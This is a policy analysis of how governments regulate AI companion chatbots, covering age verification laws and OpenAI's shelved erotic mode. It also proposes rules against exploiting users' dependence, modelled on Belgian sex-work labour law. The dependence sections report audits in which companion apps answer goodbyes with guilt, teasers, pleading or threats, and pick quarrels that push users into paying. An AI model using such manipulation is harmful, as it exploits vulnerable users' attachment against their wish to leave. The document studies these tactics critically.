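China combines checks on companies with rules about how companions behave. Since 2023, providers of public generative AI services that could influence public opinion have had to undergo a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the authorities. The national rules of July 2026 added bans on inducing emotional dependence and on AI partners for minors.

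The draft of those rules, which China's internet regulator published in December 2025, would repeat safety checks as a service grew. A provider would assess its safety when it launched humanlike features, and again if it reached a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. App stores would verify that the provider had done these assessments. The draft also proposed a reminder after two hours of continuous use, and having a human take over a conversation if a user spoke of suicide.

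Requiring more tests of larger services is a sensible answer to the problem of fixed costs, because larger services can do more damage and can afford more testing. But even ByteDance and Alibaba, which could easily afford the tests, withdrew their custom characters rather than risk breaking the broader prohibitions.

### The case for general law

A government could also enforce the laws that apply to every business, without adding a special system. Rauh and colleagues examined five apps, and their findings give a good idea of how much those laws already cover. The companies behind two of the apps, Linky and Nomi, said they could use people's data for "any purpose", which breaks European data protection law. Four apps had terms that let the company change them immediately and without notice, and all five had terms implying that users were responsible for their own safety. Rauh and colleagues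 also recommend special rules, but they point out that regulators could investigate the privacy failures at once.

The main advantage of general law is that it applies to every company, with or without a license. A fringe app that never applied for a license must still be honest about its prices and use its customers' data lawfully. General law also covers the general-purpose assistants that many people use as companions, so nobody has to define "companion" first. And it doesn't favor large companies that can afford an approval process.

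ITIF's *AI Companions Risk Over-Regulation with State Legislation* criticises a North Carolina bill that would give platforms a "duty of loyalty" to users. It argues that no court has settled what this duty means, so cautious companies may restrict access for everyone. It also opposes a Minnesota bill that would bar minors from recreational chatbots. The closures at Doubao and Qwen suggest that ITIF's worry about vague duties is justified.

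But ITIF considers several special rules reasonable in addition to general law, including limits on virtual rewards that work like gambling, clear notices that a chatbot isn't human, and the involvement of licensed professionals in designing mental health chatbots. Its examples of benefits, such as a patient tutor or a companion that helps someone process emotions, are mostly hypothetical, and few involve a romantic or sexual companion.

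Ordinary law is weakest against slow harms such as growing dependence, which would be almost as hard for a regulator to prove as for an injured user. A licence can make the company pay to look for such harms, but it doesn't solve the problem by itself, because an authority that can't measure a harm after it happens can't test for it before granting a licence.

General law can also be slow or clumsy, as Italy's use of data protection law against Replika showed. A legislature that followed New Zealand's example would leave the market open and enforce existing law, while adding a few duties for every provider, such as reporting serious incidents and fixing dangerous behaviour when a regulator orders it. It would also have to pay for inspectors, because the officials who enforce general law have every other industry to watch. Licensing has staffing problems too, as in Germany, where many of the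 officials responsible for permits had no training.

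## Can age checks keep minors out?

Age checks can keep most minors away from erotic chatbots, but every method lets some in and turns some adults away. While OpenAI was preparing an erotic mode for ChatGPT, which it later shelved, its age-check system reportedly mistook about 12% of minors for adults. From January 2027, New York will require chatbot companies to treat every user as a child until they have established that the user is an adult. Mistakes will then also affect adults who have never wanted an erotic chatbot.

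### Four ways to establish age

Most chatbots set a minimum age of 13, and many providers rely mainly on the age a user declares at sign-up, according to Olunrewaju, in *How countries are regulating AI companion chatbots to protect children*. A child can get past that by typing a different year. There are four stronger methods, each with its own weaknesses:

| Method | How a minor may get in | How an adult may be kept out | What the adult reveals |
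|---|---|---|---|
| Identity document, often matched to a selfie | Borrows or forges one | Has none, or won't show it | Name, date of birth and face |
| Face estimation, in which software guesses age from a picture | Looks older | Looks younger | Face |
| Behavioural prediction from the way someone uses an account | Uses the service as an adult would | Uses it as a teenager would, perhaps because they teach | Habits and topics of conversation |
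| Signal from the phone or app store | Uses a parent's phone | The phone has the wrong age | An age bracket |

Estimating age from a face is least reliable around 18, because a 17-year-old and a 19-year-old look much alike. A service can ask for ID from anyone estimated to be under 25. Very few 14-year-olds would then pass on the face check alone, but most adults aged 18 to 24 would have to show ID.

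ChatGPT combines several methods of checking age. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) describes a model that estimates age from how long an account has existed, when its owner is active and what age they gave. The model may also use the general topics they discuss, according to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*. If the estimate is uncertain, the user gets a teenage version with less sexual and romantic role-play. An adult can leave this version by sending a live selfie or an identity document to Persona, an outside company, which deletes the picture within seven days and gives OpenAI only a date of birth or an estimated age. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that many misclassified adults minded having to give more personal details.

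Identifying a teenager correctly helps only if the teenage version is safer. In October 2026 the nonprofit Common Sense Media published tests of ChatGPT for Teens, which OpenAI had launched in August, and called the product an "unacceptable risk". *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* (Dupré, 2026) quotes the nonprofit's director of AI programs, who said the new version didn't act very differently from the old one. His examples were alerts to parents, behaving like a friend and doing homework, so we can't tell from them whether the limits on sexual role-play work.

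### OpenAI's adult mode

In August 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he was proud that the company had not added a "sex bot avatar" to ChatGPT (Fortune, 2025). Two months later he announced that adults would be able to have erotic conversations with it. He was confident that OpenAI could keep minors out, and wanted to "treat adult users like adults".

OpenAI planned to launch ChatGPT's erotic mode in December 2025, then in the first quarter of 2026. In January its advisory board on wellbeing unanimously opposed the plan. The members thought that erotica could foster unhealthy dependence and that minors would get around the age checks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which draws on the Wall Street Journal. One member warned against creating a "sexy suicide coach", thinking of users who had killed themselves after forming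 intense bonds with ChatGPT.

The engineers also struggled to filter out scenes of incest and bestiality that models produced when trained on sexual material. Some investors thought the likely profit too small for the risk to OpenAI's reputation. On 25 March 2026 the Financial Times reported that the company had shelved the feature indefinitely and wanted long-term research on sexual chats and emotional attachment before deciding (The Next Web, *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt*, 2026). People inside OpenAI had also discussed dropping the project for good (The Decoder, *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags*). The feature still had no launch date in September (Crítica, *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos*, 2026).

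Age checks were therefore only one of several reasons for the retreat. According to The Next Web, the investors' objection may have been decisive. A company that sold only erotic chat would not have had that reason to stop.

### What a 12% error rate means

The Decoder reports that ChatGPT has about 100 million weekly users under 18, and that its age model "at times" classed roughly 12% of minors as adults. At that rate, about 12 million minors could have opened an erotic chat, though many might never have tried. The Next Web's figure of about 10% is a different measure, the share of all users whom the model might misclassify.

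The same error rate can be more or less serious, depending on what the age check restricts. OpenAI introduced age prediction for its general teenage protections in January 2026, while adult mode was still planned. A 15-year-old misclassified as an adult gets the ordinary ChatGPT, which still restricts erotica. With adult mode, the same mistake would have given them access to erotica.

The model scores each account on how likely its owner is to be under 18, and the company chooses the score at which an account gets the teenage version. Lowering that threshold reduces the number of minors the company misses. OpenAI doesn't seem to have published how its errors change with the threshold, so the adult figures below are invented. They assume 900 million adult users, scores that follow bell curves of the same width for adults and minors, and average scores 2.5 standard deviations apart.

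| Threshold | Minors passed as adults | Adults treated as minors |
|---|---|---|
| Loose | 12% (12 million) | 9% (83 million) |
| Stricter | 5% (5 million) | 20% (177 million) |
| Very strict | 1% (1 million) | 43% (388 million) |

Going from the loose threshold to the very strict one keeps out 11 million more minors and puts about 305 million more adults in the teenage version. Even at the loose threshold, nearly half of the people the system treats as minors are adults (83 million out of 171 million), because there are nine adults for every minor. Only a better model or better information about users would reduce both errors at once.

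Many of those adults would hardly notice, and the rest could send a selfie. This suggests using prediction for the general protections and a second check before erotic chat. If the 12 million minors at the loose threshold all tried a face check that wrongly accepts 5% of minors, 600,000 would get through. The real number would probably be higher, because 17-year-olds are hard to tell from adults with either method. It is unclear whether OpenAI planned a second check. The Next Web says the company relied on prediction rather than identity checks, but The Decoder mentions code in the app for verifying that users were 18 or older.

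### New York: a child until shown to be an adult

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's law on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. *S. 9051--B* (New York State Senate, 2026) covers nearly any generative AI that holds a continuing conversation, whether or not the provider sells it as a companion. It exempts workplace tools, as well as customer service, technical and research assistants that can't discuss other subjects. ChatGPT can talk about almost anything, so it probably isn't exempt.

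The law lists twelve "unsafe" features. Some are things few people would want to offer a child, such as sexually explicit output, the promotion of suicide or drug abuse, or encouragement to keep the conversations secret. Others are common in chatbots. A chatbot may not suggest to a minor that it is human or has feelings, imply a personal or professional relationship with the user, offer personal opinions or emotional appeals, flatter, or ask about emotions unprompted. It may not use what the user said about their health or private life more than twelve hours earlier or in a previous session. The list also covers deceiving minors about whether the chatbot is a machine, putting engagement ahead of safety, and any other feature simulating companionship that the attorney general adds by regulation.

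A company may offer these features only after using an approved method to determine that the user isn't a minor. In *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, the Business Council, an employers' group, objected that an earlier draft's duty to check age contradicted the bill's "actual knowledge" standard. The final text still defines a covered minor as someone the company actually knows to be under 18. But it also requires the age check, so a company that avoids finding out users' ages can't offer the features to anyone.

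Until the attorney general's rules on age checks take effect, a company must use a reasonable method that guards against circumvention. It can accept a user's statement that they are a minor, but not that they are an adult. It must offer more than one method, including one that needs no government document or keeps the user anonymous to the company. It must delete the information immediately after the check unless another law requires keeping it. Penalties can reach $25,000 per violation.

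The memory rule shows how the default can harm users. *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (Brinsa, 2026) repeats an example from the Future of Privacy Forum. A child tells a chatbot about a peanut allergy and asks the next day about a chocolate bar that contains peanuts. The chatbot might not be allowed to use the earlier message to warn the child. An adult who has not proved their age would be in the same position.

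It is also unclear whether a single bad reply breaks the law, since a feature counts as unsafe if it produces the forbidden output "at any point" in an interaction. If one reply is enough, New York has the problem Connecticut avoided by dropping its "capable of" test. The attorney general could settle much of this by publishing what counts as adequate prevention.

The Express Tribune's *New York bans AI chatbots from posing as companions to children* (2026) reports that Common Sense Media called the law "the strongest kids' AI safety bill in the country", while the industry group Tech:NYC objected to its vague language. Tech:NYC fears that teenagers will lose tutoring and coding tools. A small company might plausibly exclude minors rather than redesign its chatbot, though a homework assistant doesn't need to claim to have feelings.

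### California, Colorado and Georgia

California's Adam's Law, which the governor signed on 10 September 2026, lets companies choose between determining each user's age and giving everyone the protections meant for children. The law covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs over several conversations, which probably includes some general assistants.

Eichen and Leong (2026) explain in *Adam's Law* that another California law requires operating systems to collect the user's age when someone sets up an account. Apps then receive one of four age brackets: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or 18 and over. A chatbot opened in a web browser may not receive this information. The company must then meet the standard in California's 2024 social media law, for which the attorney general has proposed rules. The proposed rules accept face analysis, government documents and cryptographic proofs that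 reveal only whether someone is a minor, but they reject self-declaration.

Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), a child's chatbot by default has no lasting memory of conversations and sends no push notifications. The child can use it for up to an hour at a time and two hours a day, and only a parent can change these settings. The company must also take reasonable measures against fourteen kinds of behaviour, including obscene material, simulated romantic interest and excessive flattery. Prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 for each affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one, and a child who suffers actual harm can sue.

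A company that chooses to protect everyone can't change a user's default settings until it actually knows that the user is not a child. An adult who won't prove their age would be limited to two hours a day. Few subscription-funded companion apps could accept that limit, so they will probably check ages. Those that exclude minors escape most of the law's other duties, including the risk assessment and the audits. This makes excluding teenagers cheaper than building a safe version for them. That incentive suits an erotic app but is less welcome for a general assistant.

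"Reasonable measures" is a looser standard than New York's. Even so, business groups led by the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill unless legislators amended it, and American Innovators Network argued that it would cost startups disproportionately more (California State Assembly's *SB 1119*). Legislators partly addressed that complaint by exempting companies with revenue below $500 million from the audits until 2032.

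Colorado will require age estimation from any publicly available conversational AI service. Eichen and Leong expect largely the same techniques to satisfy both Colorado's and California's requirements. A separate Colorado act requires operating system providers and app stores to supply age signals, but protects those that try in good faith from liability when a signal is wrong (Colorado General Assembly's *SB26-051* (2026)). This protection is fair to the companies but weakens their incentive to find mistakes. State analysts expect the chatbot law to add only minimal government workload (Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *HB 26-1263* (2026)), which doesn't suggest much inspection.

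Georgia's law, the General Assembly's *Senate Bill 540* (2026), applies more narrowly, to AI companion chatbots, and requires age verification "in certain circumstances". It also bans sexually explicit chat and simulated romance with minors. PolicyRisk's *Georgia SB 540* describes the required check as commercially reasonable and matched to the risk of the feature. A company can therefore require a document before explicit role-play and use a less strict check for other features, which is more sensible than a single standard. Information collected for the check may not be sold or used for other purposes.

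| State | Services covered | Duty concerning age | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | Nearly all conversational generative AI | Establish that a user is an adult before offering twelve features | 1 January 2027 |
| California | Chatbots capable of meeting social needs | Determine age, or protect everyone as a child | 1 January 2027, most other duties from 1 July |
| Colorado | Publicly available conversational AI | Estimate age | 1 January 2027 |
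| Georgia | AI companion chatbots | Check age in certain circumstances, in proportion to risk | 1 July 2027 |

### Laws written for websites

More than 20 American states require age checks on pornographic websites, usually if at least a third of a site's material is sexual. Tech Policy Press' *When Age Assurance Laws Meet Chatbots* (2025) explains that this threshold doesn't work for chatbots because they have no existing library of material to count and label. A chatbot generates each reply when a user writes to it, and the same request may produce different replies.

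The AlienChat case shows how awkward the one-third threshold would be to apply. Chinese examiners classed 29% of sampled chats as obscene, just under a third, and they could measure this only by reading private conversations. American courts define obscenity differently, but they would have the same difficulty measuring any percentage.

Britain's Online Safety Act requires "highly effective" age checks on services that allow pornography, whatever share of their content is pornographic. Its regulator, Ofcom, accepts methods such as estimating age from a face and matching a photo to an identity document. In November 2025 Ofcom fined Itai Tech £50,000 for lacking such checks on a site that used AI to make fake nude pictures. As passed in 2023, the Act exempts text-only pornography from these rules, so they can cover an erotic chatbot that sends pictures but may not cover one that only writes.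 According to Tech Policy Press, Ofcom has conceded that it is still unsettled how the Act's duties should work for chatbots.

In September 2025 Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, registered industry codes that explicitly cover AI companion chatbots. The codes took effect in March 2026 and require services to check users' ages before allowing sexual or self-harm content, with penalties of up to A$49.5 million. In October 2025 eSafety sent legal notices to four companion companies, including those behind Character.AI and Nomi, asking how they protected children. Because the rule depends on what a chatbot can produce, a regulator can test a chatbot by opening an account and requesting sexual or self-harm content, without calculating what share of its output is sexual.

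Tech Policy Press considers three other approaches: separate products for minors and adults, one product with filters that depend on age, and a general duty to assess and reduce risks. It expects a mix of these, which is roughly what California has chosen. Filters will sometimes fail, and a general duty is hard to enforce without more specific tests. With separate products, teenagers who find their version inferior can end up moving to less restrictive services. After earlier age-check laws, some users hid their location or moved to sites that did not comply.

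### Free speech

For decades, American courts blocked most laws that made adults prove their age to see pornography online. On 27 June 2025, the Supreme Court upheld such a Texas law 6–3 in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*. The majority reasoned that minors have no constitutional right to material that is obscene for them, so a state may check who is a minor. It considered the effect on adults incidental and applied intermediate scrutiny, under which a law must serve an important interest without burdening much more speech than necessary. The dissenters wanted strict scrutiny, which would have required Texas to show that nothing less restrictive would work as well.

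The ruling probably protects a law that requires age checks for explicit chat, since its reasoning concerns sexual material and doesn't depend on who or what produced it. It gives much less support to New York's restrictions on flattery and personal opinions, because neither is obscene, even for minors. In 2011 the same court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors, and refused to let the state create a new category of speech that it could keep from children. New York's default also affects more adults than the Texas law did, because it restricts a general assistant for adults who won't show identification, while the Texas law blocks only their access to pornography.

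New York could respond that it is regulating product design, an argument Bernstein makes about companions in general. A court may accept this argument for the memory rule, which concerns how the software uses data, but it is harder to accept for a rule against stating an opinion.

Vagueness is a separate objection. CCIA (2026), a trade association for technology companies, asked in a letter for a veto of Georgia's bill, complaining that phrases such as "designed to simulate a sustained human or human-like relationship" could cover businesses the legislature did not have in mind. The association has an interest in weaker rules, but ITIF raised much the same problem with the federal GUARD Act. A rule limited to sexually explicit conduct, which federal law already defines, would be much less open to this objection.

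### Who would rather not be identified?

Some adults will refuse an age check because they don't want anyone to know what they use, much as many German sex workers avoided registering to keep their work off official records.

German registration produces a certificate that identifies someone as a sex worker, whereas an age check only has to establish that someone is over 18. A cryptographic proof can do that without revealing the user's identity to the chatbot company or the site they visited to the issuer. If a company asks for a passport scan instead, users have to trust its promise to delete the scan. Discord, a chat platform, disclosed in October 2025 that hackers might have obtained photos of about 70,000 users' identity documents from a contractor that handled age-related appeals.

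A record of an age check on an app that sells only erotic role-play also reveals a great deal about the user, whereas the same record from ChatGPT reveals almost nothing, because hundreds of millions of people use it for all sorts of purposes. Age signals from a phone protect privacy better, since the user gives their age once, to a company that already knows who they are, and the app receives only an age bracket. But the signal is only as accurate as the age someone entered, so a teenager using a parent's old phone may be classed as an adult.

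The best arrangement for erotic services would probably be a proof of age from an independent company that doesn't learn which service asked for it, with a face check for people who have no suitable document. Regulators could test this by sending in users of known ages and publishing the share of minors who got in and the share of adults who were refused. They should also count the adults who gave up when they saw the request, because a face check that recognises 95% of adults still keeps out more than half of them if half close the page before it starts.

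## How can the law limit the exploitation of dependence?

An adult who passes an age check gets little legal protection from a companion designed to keep them talking. Lawmakers could protect the user's ability to leave without judging whether the attachment is good for them. Experiments show that a chatbot's reply to a goodbye can keep people chatting longer even when they don't expect to enjoy it, and a regulator could test for such replies cheaply. Belgium has given employed sex workers a comparable protection by letting them stop at any moment and quit without notice, while still allowing their employers to operate.

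A company exploits dependence when it designs or prices a service to profit from a user's difficulty in leaving. Charging for messages during a quarrel that the chatbot started probably fits this definition, but selling better memory to a contented subscriber doesn't. Someone may also depend heavily on a companion without being exploited, if the service does nothing to keep them from leaving.

### Replies to a goodbye

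In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. In three collections, between 11.5% and 23.2% of conversations included a farewell, and the share rose above half in the longest conversations. A company can therefore tell from a goodbye that one of its more engaged users is about to leave.

The researchers then audited six popular apps, using a language model, GPT-4o, to play the user. In each of 200 conversations per app, it exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion and then said goodbye. In the five commercial apps, 374 of 1,000 replies (37.4%) were attempts to keep the user from leaving, for example by expressing hurt, hinting at something still to come, or describing the character physically blocking the way. The rate ranged from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth app,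 Flourish, which is built for wellbeing, produced no such reply in 200 attempts, though its true rate could be as high as 1.5%.

The audit shows how the apps treat a new user after a very short chat, but not whether the companies chose these replies. On three of the apps, the researchers talked to popular characters. Other users probably wrote many of these, and some people like to write characters who are possessive lovers. But a company that knows about the replies and leaves them in place still benefits from them.

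The researchers measured the effect by having 1,161 American adults talk to an AI companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Each person received one of six replies at random and could then press a button to end the conversation or continue for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of the same replies, except that the neutral one was plainer, and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

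| Reply to the goodbye | Further messages | Further time | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 0.23 | 16 seconds | 46 |
| Hint that it has one more thing to say | 3.60 | 98 seconds | 43 |
| Character grabs the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 seconds | 74 |
| Complaint that the user hasn't answered | 1.46 | 55 seconds | 60 |
| Surprise that the user is leaving already | 0.98 | 43 seconds | 48 |
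| Plea that it exists only for the user | 0.93 | 42 seconds | 70 |

The hint produced about 16 times as many messages as the neutral farewell (the paper's headline figure is "up to 14×"). The ratio is so large mainly because hardly anyone answered the neutral farewell. Participants who saw the hint stayed less than a minute and a half longer, and many of their messages just asked what the chatbot was going to say. Participants were also paid to talk to a companion they had just met, so the experiment can't show how long an attached user would stay.

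The result is worrying because of why people stayed. The researchers read 250 conversations in which someone had written back after a manipulative reply. In 75% of them the person repeated that they wanted to leave, and in 43% they answered politely, as if to avoid hurting the chatbot's feelings. In a repeat of the experiment with 1,160 people, the hint made them more curious but no more likely to expect to enjoy continuing. It worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen.

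The last column of the table matters most for the law. Clingy replies made people want to quit the app, so a company has a commercial reason to remove them. People rated the hint as more manipulative than a neutral farewell, but it kept them longest and didn't make them want to quit, so competition between apps probably won't get rid of it.

Companions can also discourage a user from leaving for good. Rauh and colleagues told five apps that they were going to unsubscribe and delete them. Nomi's companion answered, "Wait, please don't go! I value our friendship and would miss you deeply". Replika and Linky asked why, while HiWaifu's character walked away. These were single messages, so they don't show how often each app responds this way.

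Chen and Hiniker (2026), in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, interviewed 16 people who had begun a romantic relationship with an AI as young adults, and read chat excerpts that 13 of them shared. One woman had decided to delete Replika after her exams, but its farewell "made me second-guess everything". When another woman tried to break up with a possessive character on Character.AI, the character threatened to kill itself, which frightened her enough to put her off trying another AI relationship. A user had based that character on a mentally ill figure from a book, so the threat may have come from the role as much as from the platform's design.

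### Rewards, prices and quarrels

Rauh and colleagues looked for "dark patterns", designs that benefit the company at the user's expense. In November 2025 they recorded a scripted session with each of the five apps. Two researchers independently marked most of each recording. They found 87 cases of misleading, late or missing information, 100 of skewed or restricted choices, and 89 that fitted neither group. More than half of the skewed choices involved how the app presented the options, such as a large "subscribe" button beside a small "X". Four of the five apps didn't explain clearly how to unsubscribe.

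These counts don't rank the apps by harm. Replika had 50 dark patterns in the first two groups and Paradot had 31, but an app with more screens gives researchers more places to find them.

Some of the designs reward daily use. Replika, Linky and Paradot give users virtual currency the first time they open the app each day. Linky puts the daily reward on its subscription screen, so anyone who collects it also sees the subscription offer. The audit documented these features, but it didn't measure how much longer people use an app because of them, or how many spend more than they intended.

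One participant's account in Chen and Hiniker's study links attachment to payment more directly. When she argued with her AI boyfriend on an app called BIMOBIMO, he would angrily block her. Winning him back took so many messages that she ran out of free ones and had to pay for more. This is one user's account, and it doesn't show whether the company planned the quarrels, but the company made money from her wish to make up because it charged for extra messages.

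Chen and Hiniker call such designs "relationship-based deceptive patterns" because they use people's impulse to build and look after relationships. The study had 16 participants, and the researchers approached some of them because they had posted about their experiences, so it can't show how common these designs are. It is most useful as a list of behaviours for a regulator to test.

### Belgium's contract for sex workers

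Belgium long allowed people to sell sex but treated anyone who employed them as a procurer. Most courts held that an employment contract for sex work was void, so a worker whose boss withheld her wages would lose in court. Ramlot (2025), in *From Legal Grey Area to Legal Recognition*, describes how parliament changed this. In February 2022 it stopped employers from using the contract's invalidity against the worker. Since 1 December 2024, licensed employers have been able to hire sex workers legally.

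Article 7 of the Belgian Chamber of Representatives' *Wetsontwerp houdende bepalingen betreffende sekswerk onder arbeidsovereenkomst* (2024) sets out the worker's main rights. She may refuse a client or a particular act, stop at any time, and set her own conditions. If she does, the employer must keep paying her normal wage and may not punish her. An employer that dismisses her within six months of a refusal must prove that the refusal was not the reason, or pay her six months' gross wages on top of the usual compensation. Article 8 lets her quit without giving notice or owing anything.

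Belgian law also requires an employer to be a company or other legal entity based in Belgium, and bars it from handing its authority over workers to a subcontractor. The employer must provide an emergency button that connects the worker to a named person available throughout her shift. Sex workers' organisations may enter the premises to promote safe sex and help put the protections into practice. Employers must also pass a criminal record check, according to HRWF's *BELGIUM*. Belgium thus combines decriminalisation with licensing for employers, while people who sell sex on their own need no such licence.

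Supporters expect the law to shift power towards workers. OPB's *Belgium becomes first country to give sex workers robust labor rights* (2024) quotes Mel Meliciousss, a member of the sex workers' union UTSOPI, who believes it will protect people in the industry much better. Isala (2025), a Belgian group that opposes the trade, argues that the right to refuse will fail in practice because employees depend on their jobs and will probably come under pressure.

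Isala also points to a rule that lets a worker or her employer call in a government service if she refuses more than ten times in six months. That could intimidate her, but the service's task is to hear both sides and check whether the employer has followed the rules on wellbeing at work. The law gives it no power to make her accept a client.

There is little evidence about the results of Belgium's labour law for sex workers. Belga News Agency's *Belgium officially recognises first employer of sex workers under new labour law* reports that the first approved business is a sex club near Gembloux. One approval shows that the procedure works, but not whether employees feel free to refuse. Ramlot warned in 2025 that some employers might operate secretly without a licence, and expected the Constitutional Court to rule in 2026 on a challenge to the law. The law doesn't cover the self-employed or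 anyone who works in pornography, in striptease or by webcam, according to Violett, a Belgian support organisation for sex workers.

### A right to leave an AI companion

The Belgian law restrains an operator who has power over someone who finds it hard to leave. A sex worker would lose her wages by leaving, while a user of an AI companion would lose the relationship. The operator gains from this difficulty in both cases, so this part of the law applies to AI companions better than rules about condoms or brothel premises do.

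| Belgian rule | Possible equivalent for an AI companion |
|---|---|
| Refuse an act without penalty | Turn off sexual content or another subject, without losing levels or features |
| Stop at any time | Say goodbye without receiving a plea, a question or a teaser |
| Quit without notice | Cancel and delete in the settings, without having to tell the character |
| Employer must justify a dismissal that follows a refusal | Company must justify any charge that follows a cancellation |
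| Emergency button connected to a person | A quick way to reach human staff |
| Outside organisations may enter | Independent researchers may test goodbyes and cancellations |

The measure in the first row would have helped a woman in Chen and Hiniker's study whose companion steered every subject towards sex. She told it that she disliked this and argued with it, but it continued. A setting outside the chat would not have depended on how the chatbot responded to her.

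The rule in the second row should allow the chatbot one short farewell after a clear goodbye, and forbid it to object, ask a question or hint at something it is holding back. A ban on guilt alone would miss the hint that there is "one more thing", which makes people curious and was the most effective reply in the experiment. To enforce the rule, a regulator could repeat the audit by De Freitas and colleagues with a few hundred goodbyes per app and publish the rates. The company would also have to apply the rule to characters written by users, since the person saying goodbye may not know who wrote them.

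The rule also needs an exception for users who may be in danger. If someone has talked about suicide and then says goodbye, the chatbot should ask whether they are safe and offer help. A company that removed every follow-up question to pass the regulator's test could make its product more dangerous.

Requiring companies to make cancellation easy would take less new law. Chen and Hiniker cite Match Group, a dating company that the US Federal Trade Commission sued in 2019 over advertisements based on fake love interests. A permanent order now restricts the company's deceptive advertising and requires simpler cancellation. The same approach could apply to a companion that sends pleading messages when a customer tries to unsubscribe.

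Under Belgium's 2022 reform, a sex worker can claim her wages even if her employer had no right to hire her, so an employer can't escape its duties by operating without authorisation. A customer's right to leave an AI companion should likewise bind every provider, licensed or not. If a foreign app kept charging after a cancellation, the customer's bank could return the money.

Isala's objection applies here too, because a right to leave helps only people who can bring themselves to use it. One man in Chen and Hiniker's study wanted to give up Kindroid but went back because the characters' moving faces seemed so lifelike. An honest goodbye and a simple cancellation form would not have kept him away. Self-exclusion, which gamblers already use, might have helped him. The user asks the company to lock the account for a chosen period and can't undo the lock if they change their mind before it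 ends.

### What twelve state laws give adults

All twelve American state laws that Tobey and colleagues compared require companies to tell users that they are talking to an AI, to detect suicidal thoughts, and to refer users who have them to help. These duties protect adults as well as children.

Ten of the twelve laws give minors extra protection. They generally require companies to take reasonable measures against emotional manipulation and rewards that prolong use, and to provide parental controls. Tobey and colleagues list these limits only among the protections for minors. Adults in these states will therefore be told that the companion is software, and should receive a helpline number in a crisis, but the companion laws seem to do little to stop a company from having its companion plead with them to stay when they say goodbye. Washington does at least require companies to prevent companions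 from telling users of any age that they are human.

Under New York's new list of restricted features, adults who prove their age gain access to ordinary features such as memory but lose the law's protection against emotional appeals. A state could avoid this by separating features that are unsuitable for children from tactics that no customer should face.

The duty that all twelve states chose, telling users that a chatbot isn't human, is probably among the weakest against attachment. New York's 2025 law requires this notice at the start of a conversation and every three hours. In *Regulating Artificial Intimacy*, Fraser, Szczuka and Ciriello (2026) consider notices inexpensive and worth having, but note that people can know a chatbot isn't human and still respond to it emotionally. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants said that he and his companion both knew she was virtual, so a notice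 would have told him nothing new, yet he was "deeply, deeply moved" when she wished she could cook for him.

Notices may help people who are really confused. Another participant concluded that her companion "probably really did love me" after it promised to find her in the real world. A rule against such claims would help her more than a label saying that an AI made them.

### Limits on rewards and spending

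A ban on rewards for daily visits would be easy to enforce for adults too. An inspector would only have to open the app on several days and check whether it gives currency, levels or discounts for coming back. Users would lose little of value, and the rule wouldn't restrict what a companion may say. But the benefit might be small, because in the British trial by Kirk and colleagues, a warmer way of talking increased attachment without any rewards.

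A spending cap would reduce what a company can earn from its most dependent customers. In an invented example, an app has 1,000 users who each pay $10 a month, and 20 of them also spend $500 a month on virtual currency. Their currency purchases make up half of the company's $20,000 monthly income, so it has a strong reason to keep them spending. A legal cap of $100 a month per user on these purchases would cut the extra spending from $10,000 to $2,000 and the company's income by 40%.

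There seems to be no study of how a spending cap would work on companion apps. The company could respond by raising the subscription price for everyone, which would hurt poorer users who had never overspent. A cap also wouldn't limit the time people spend on the app, and many users spend no money. Some of the 20 may be wealthy people who enjoy buying presents for a character and could stop whenever they liked.

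A spending limit that users set themselves would interfere less than a fixed cap. The app could ask for a monthly maximum at sign-up, show every price in ordinary money, and make users wait a few days before raising the maximum. A fixed cap makes more sense for random draws like those in Linky, where customers can't know what they will get. Lawmakers could also forbid companies to charge for messages while a character is refusing to speak to the user or demanding an apology. That would deal with the BIMOBIMO quarrels without limiting ordinary spending.

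### A general duty of care

Specific rules can only forbid tactics that somebody has noticed. Fraser and colleagues therefore propose a general duty of care. A provider would have to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm and act in its users' best interests, whether or not a regulation mentioned the tactic it used. They argue that the company has power over users because it controls a relationship they have come to rely on, and that the law often places heavier duties on people who benefit from someone else's reliance.

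Suppose a company tests two new endings to a conversation and finds that one keeps people for five more minutes, although they are no happier with the app. No existing rule mentions that ending. If the company adopted it, a duty of care would make the company's own test evidence that it had chosen to keep people longer without benefiting them.

Fraser and colleagues found the most developed measures in OpenAI's policies. OpenAI treats emotional reliance on ChatGPT as a warning sign and instructs the model to respect users' relationships with other people. But OpenAI can change its policies whenever it likes, and outsiders can't easily check whether it follows them. A legal duty would give a regulator grounds to ask whether a company is complying. This oversight might resemble Australia's online safety code, which already requires companies to assess risks in writing, handle complaints and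 report every year.

The main objection to a broad duty is uncertainty, as it was to North Carolina's proposed "duty of loyalty". Fraser and colleagues expect companies to press for detail. They warn that Britain began with a broad duty for online platforms and ended up with a set of specific rules, and that companies that follow those rules are safe. They don't want following such rules to count as a complete defence.

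A checklist goes out of date, but a duty to act in a user's "best interests" is too broad for an adult's private life. It could oblige a company to push away a contented user because a psychologist thought the user should see more people. A narrower duty would forbid a company to use any method that it knows, or should know, keeps people from leaving when they want to. A regulator could publish tests for known tactics. Companies that passed would be protected from penalties for those tactics but would remain responsible for new ones.

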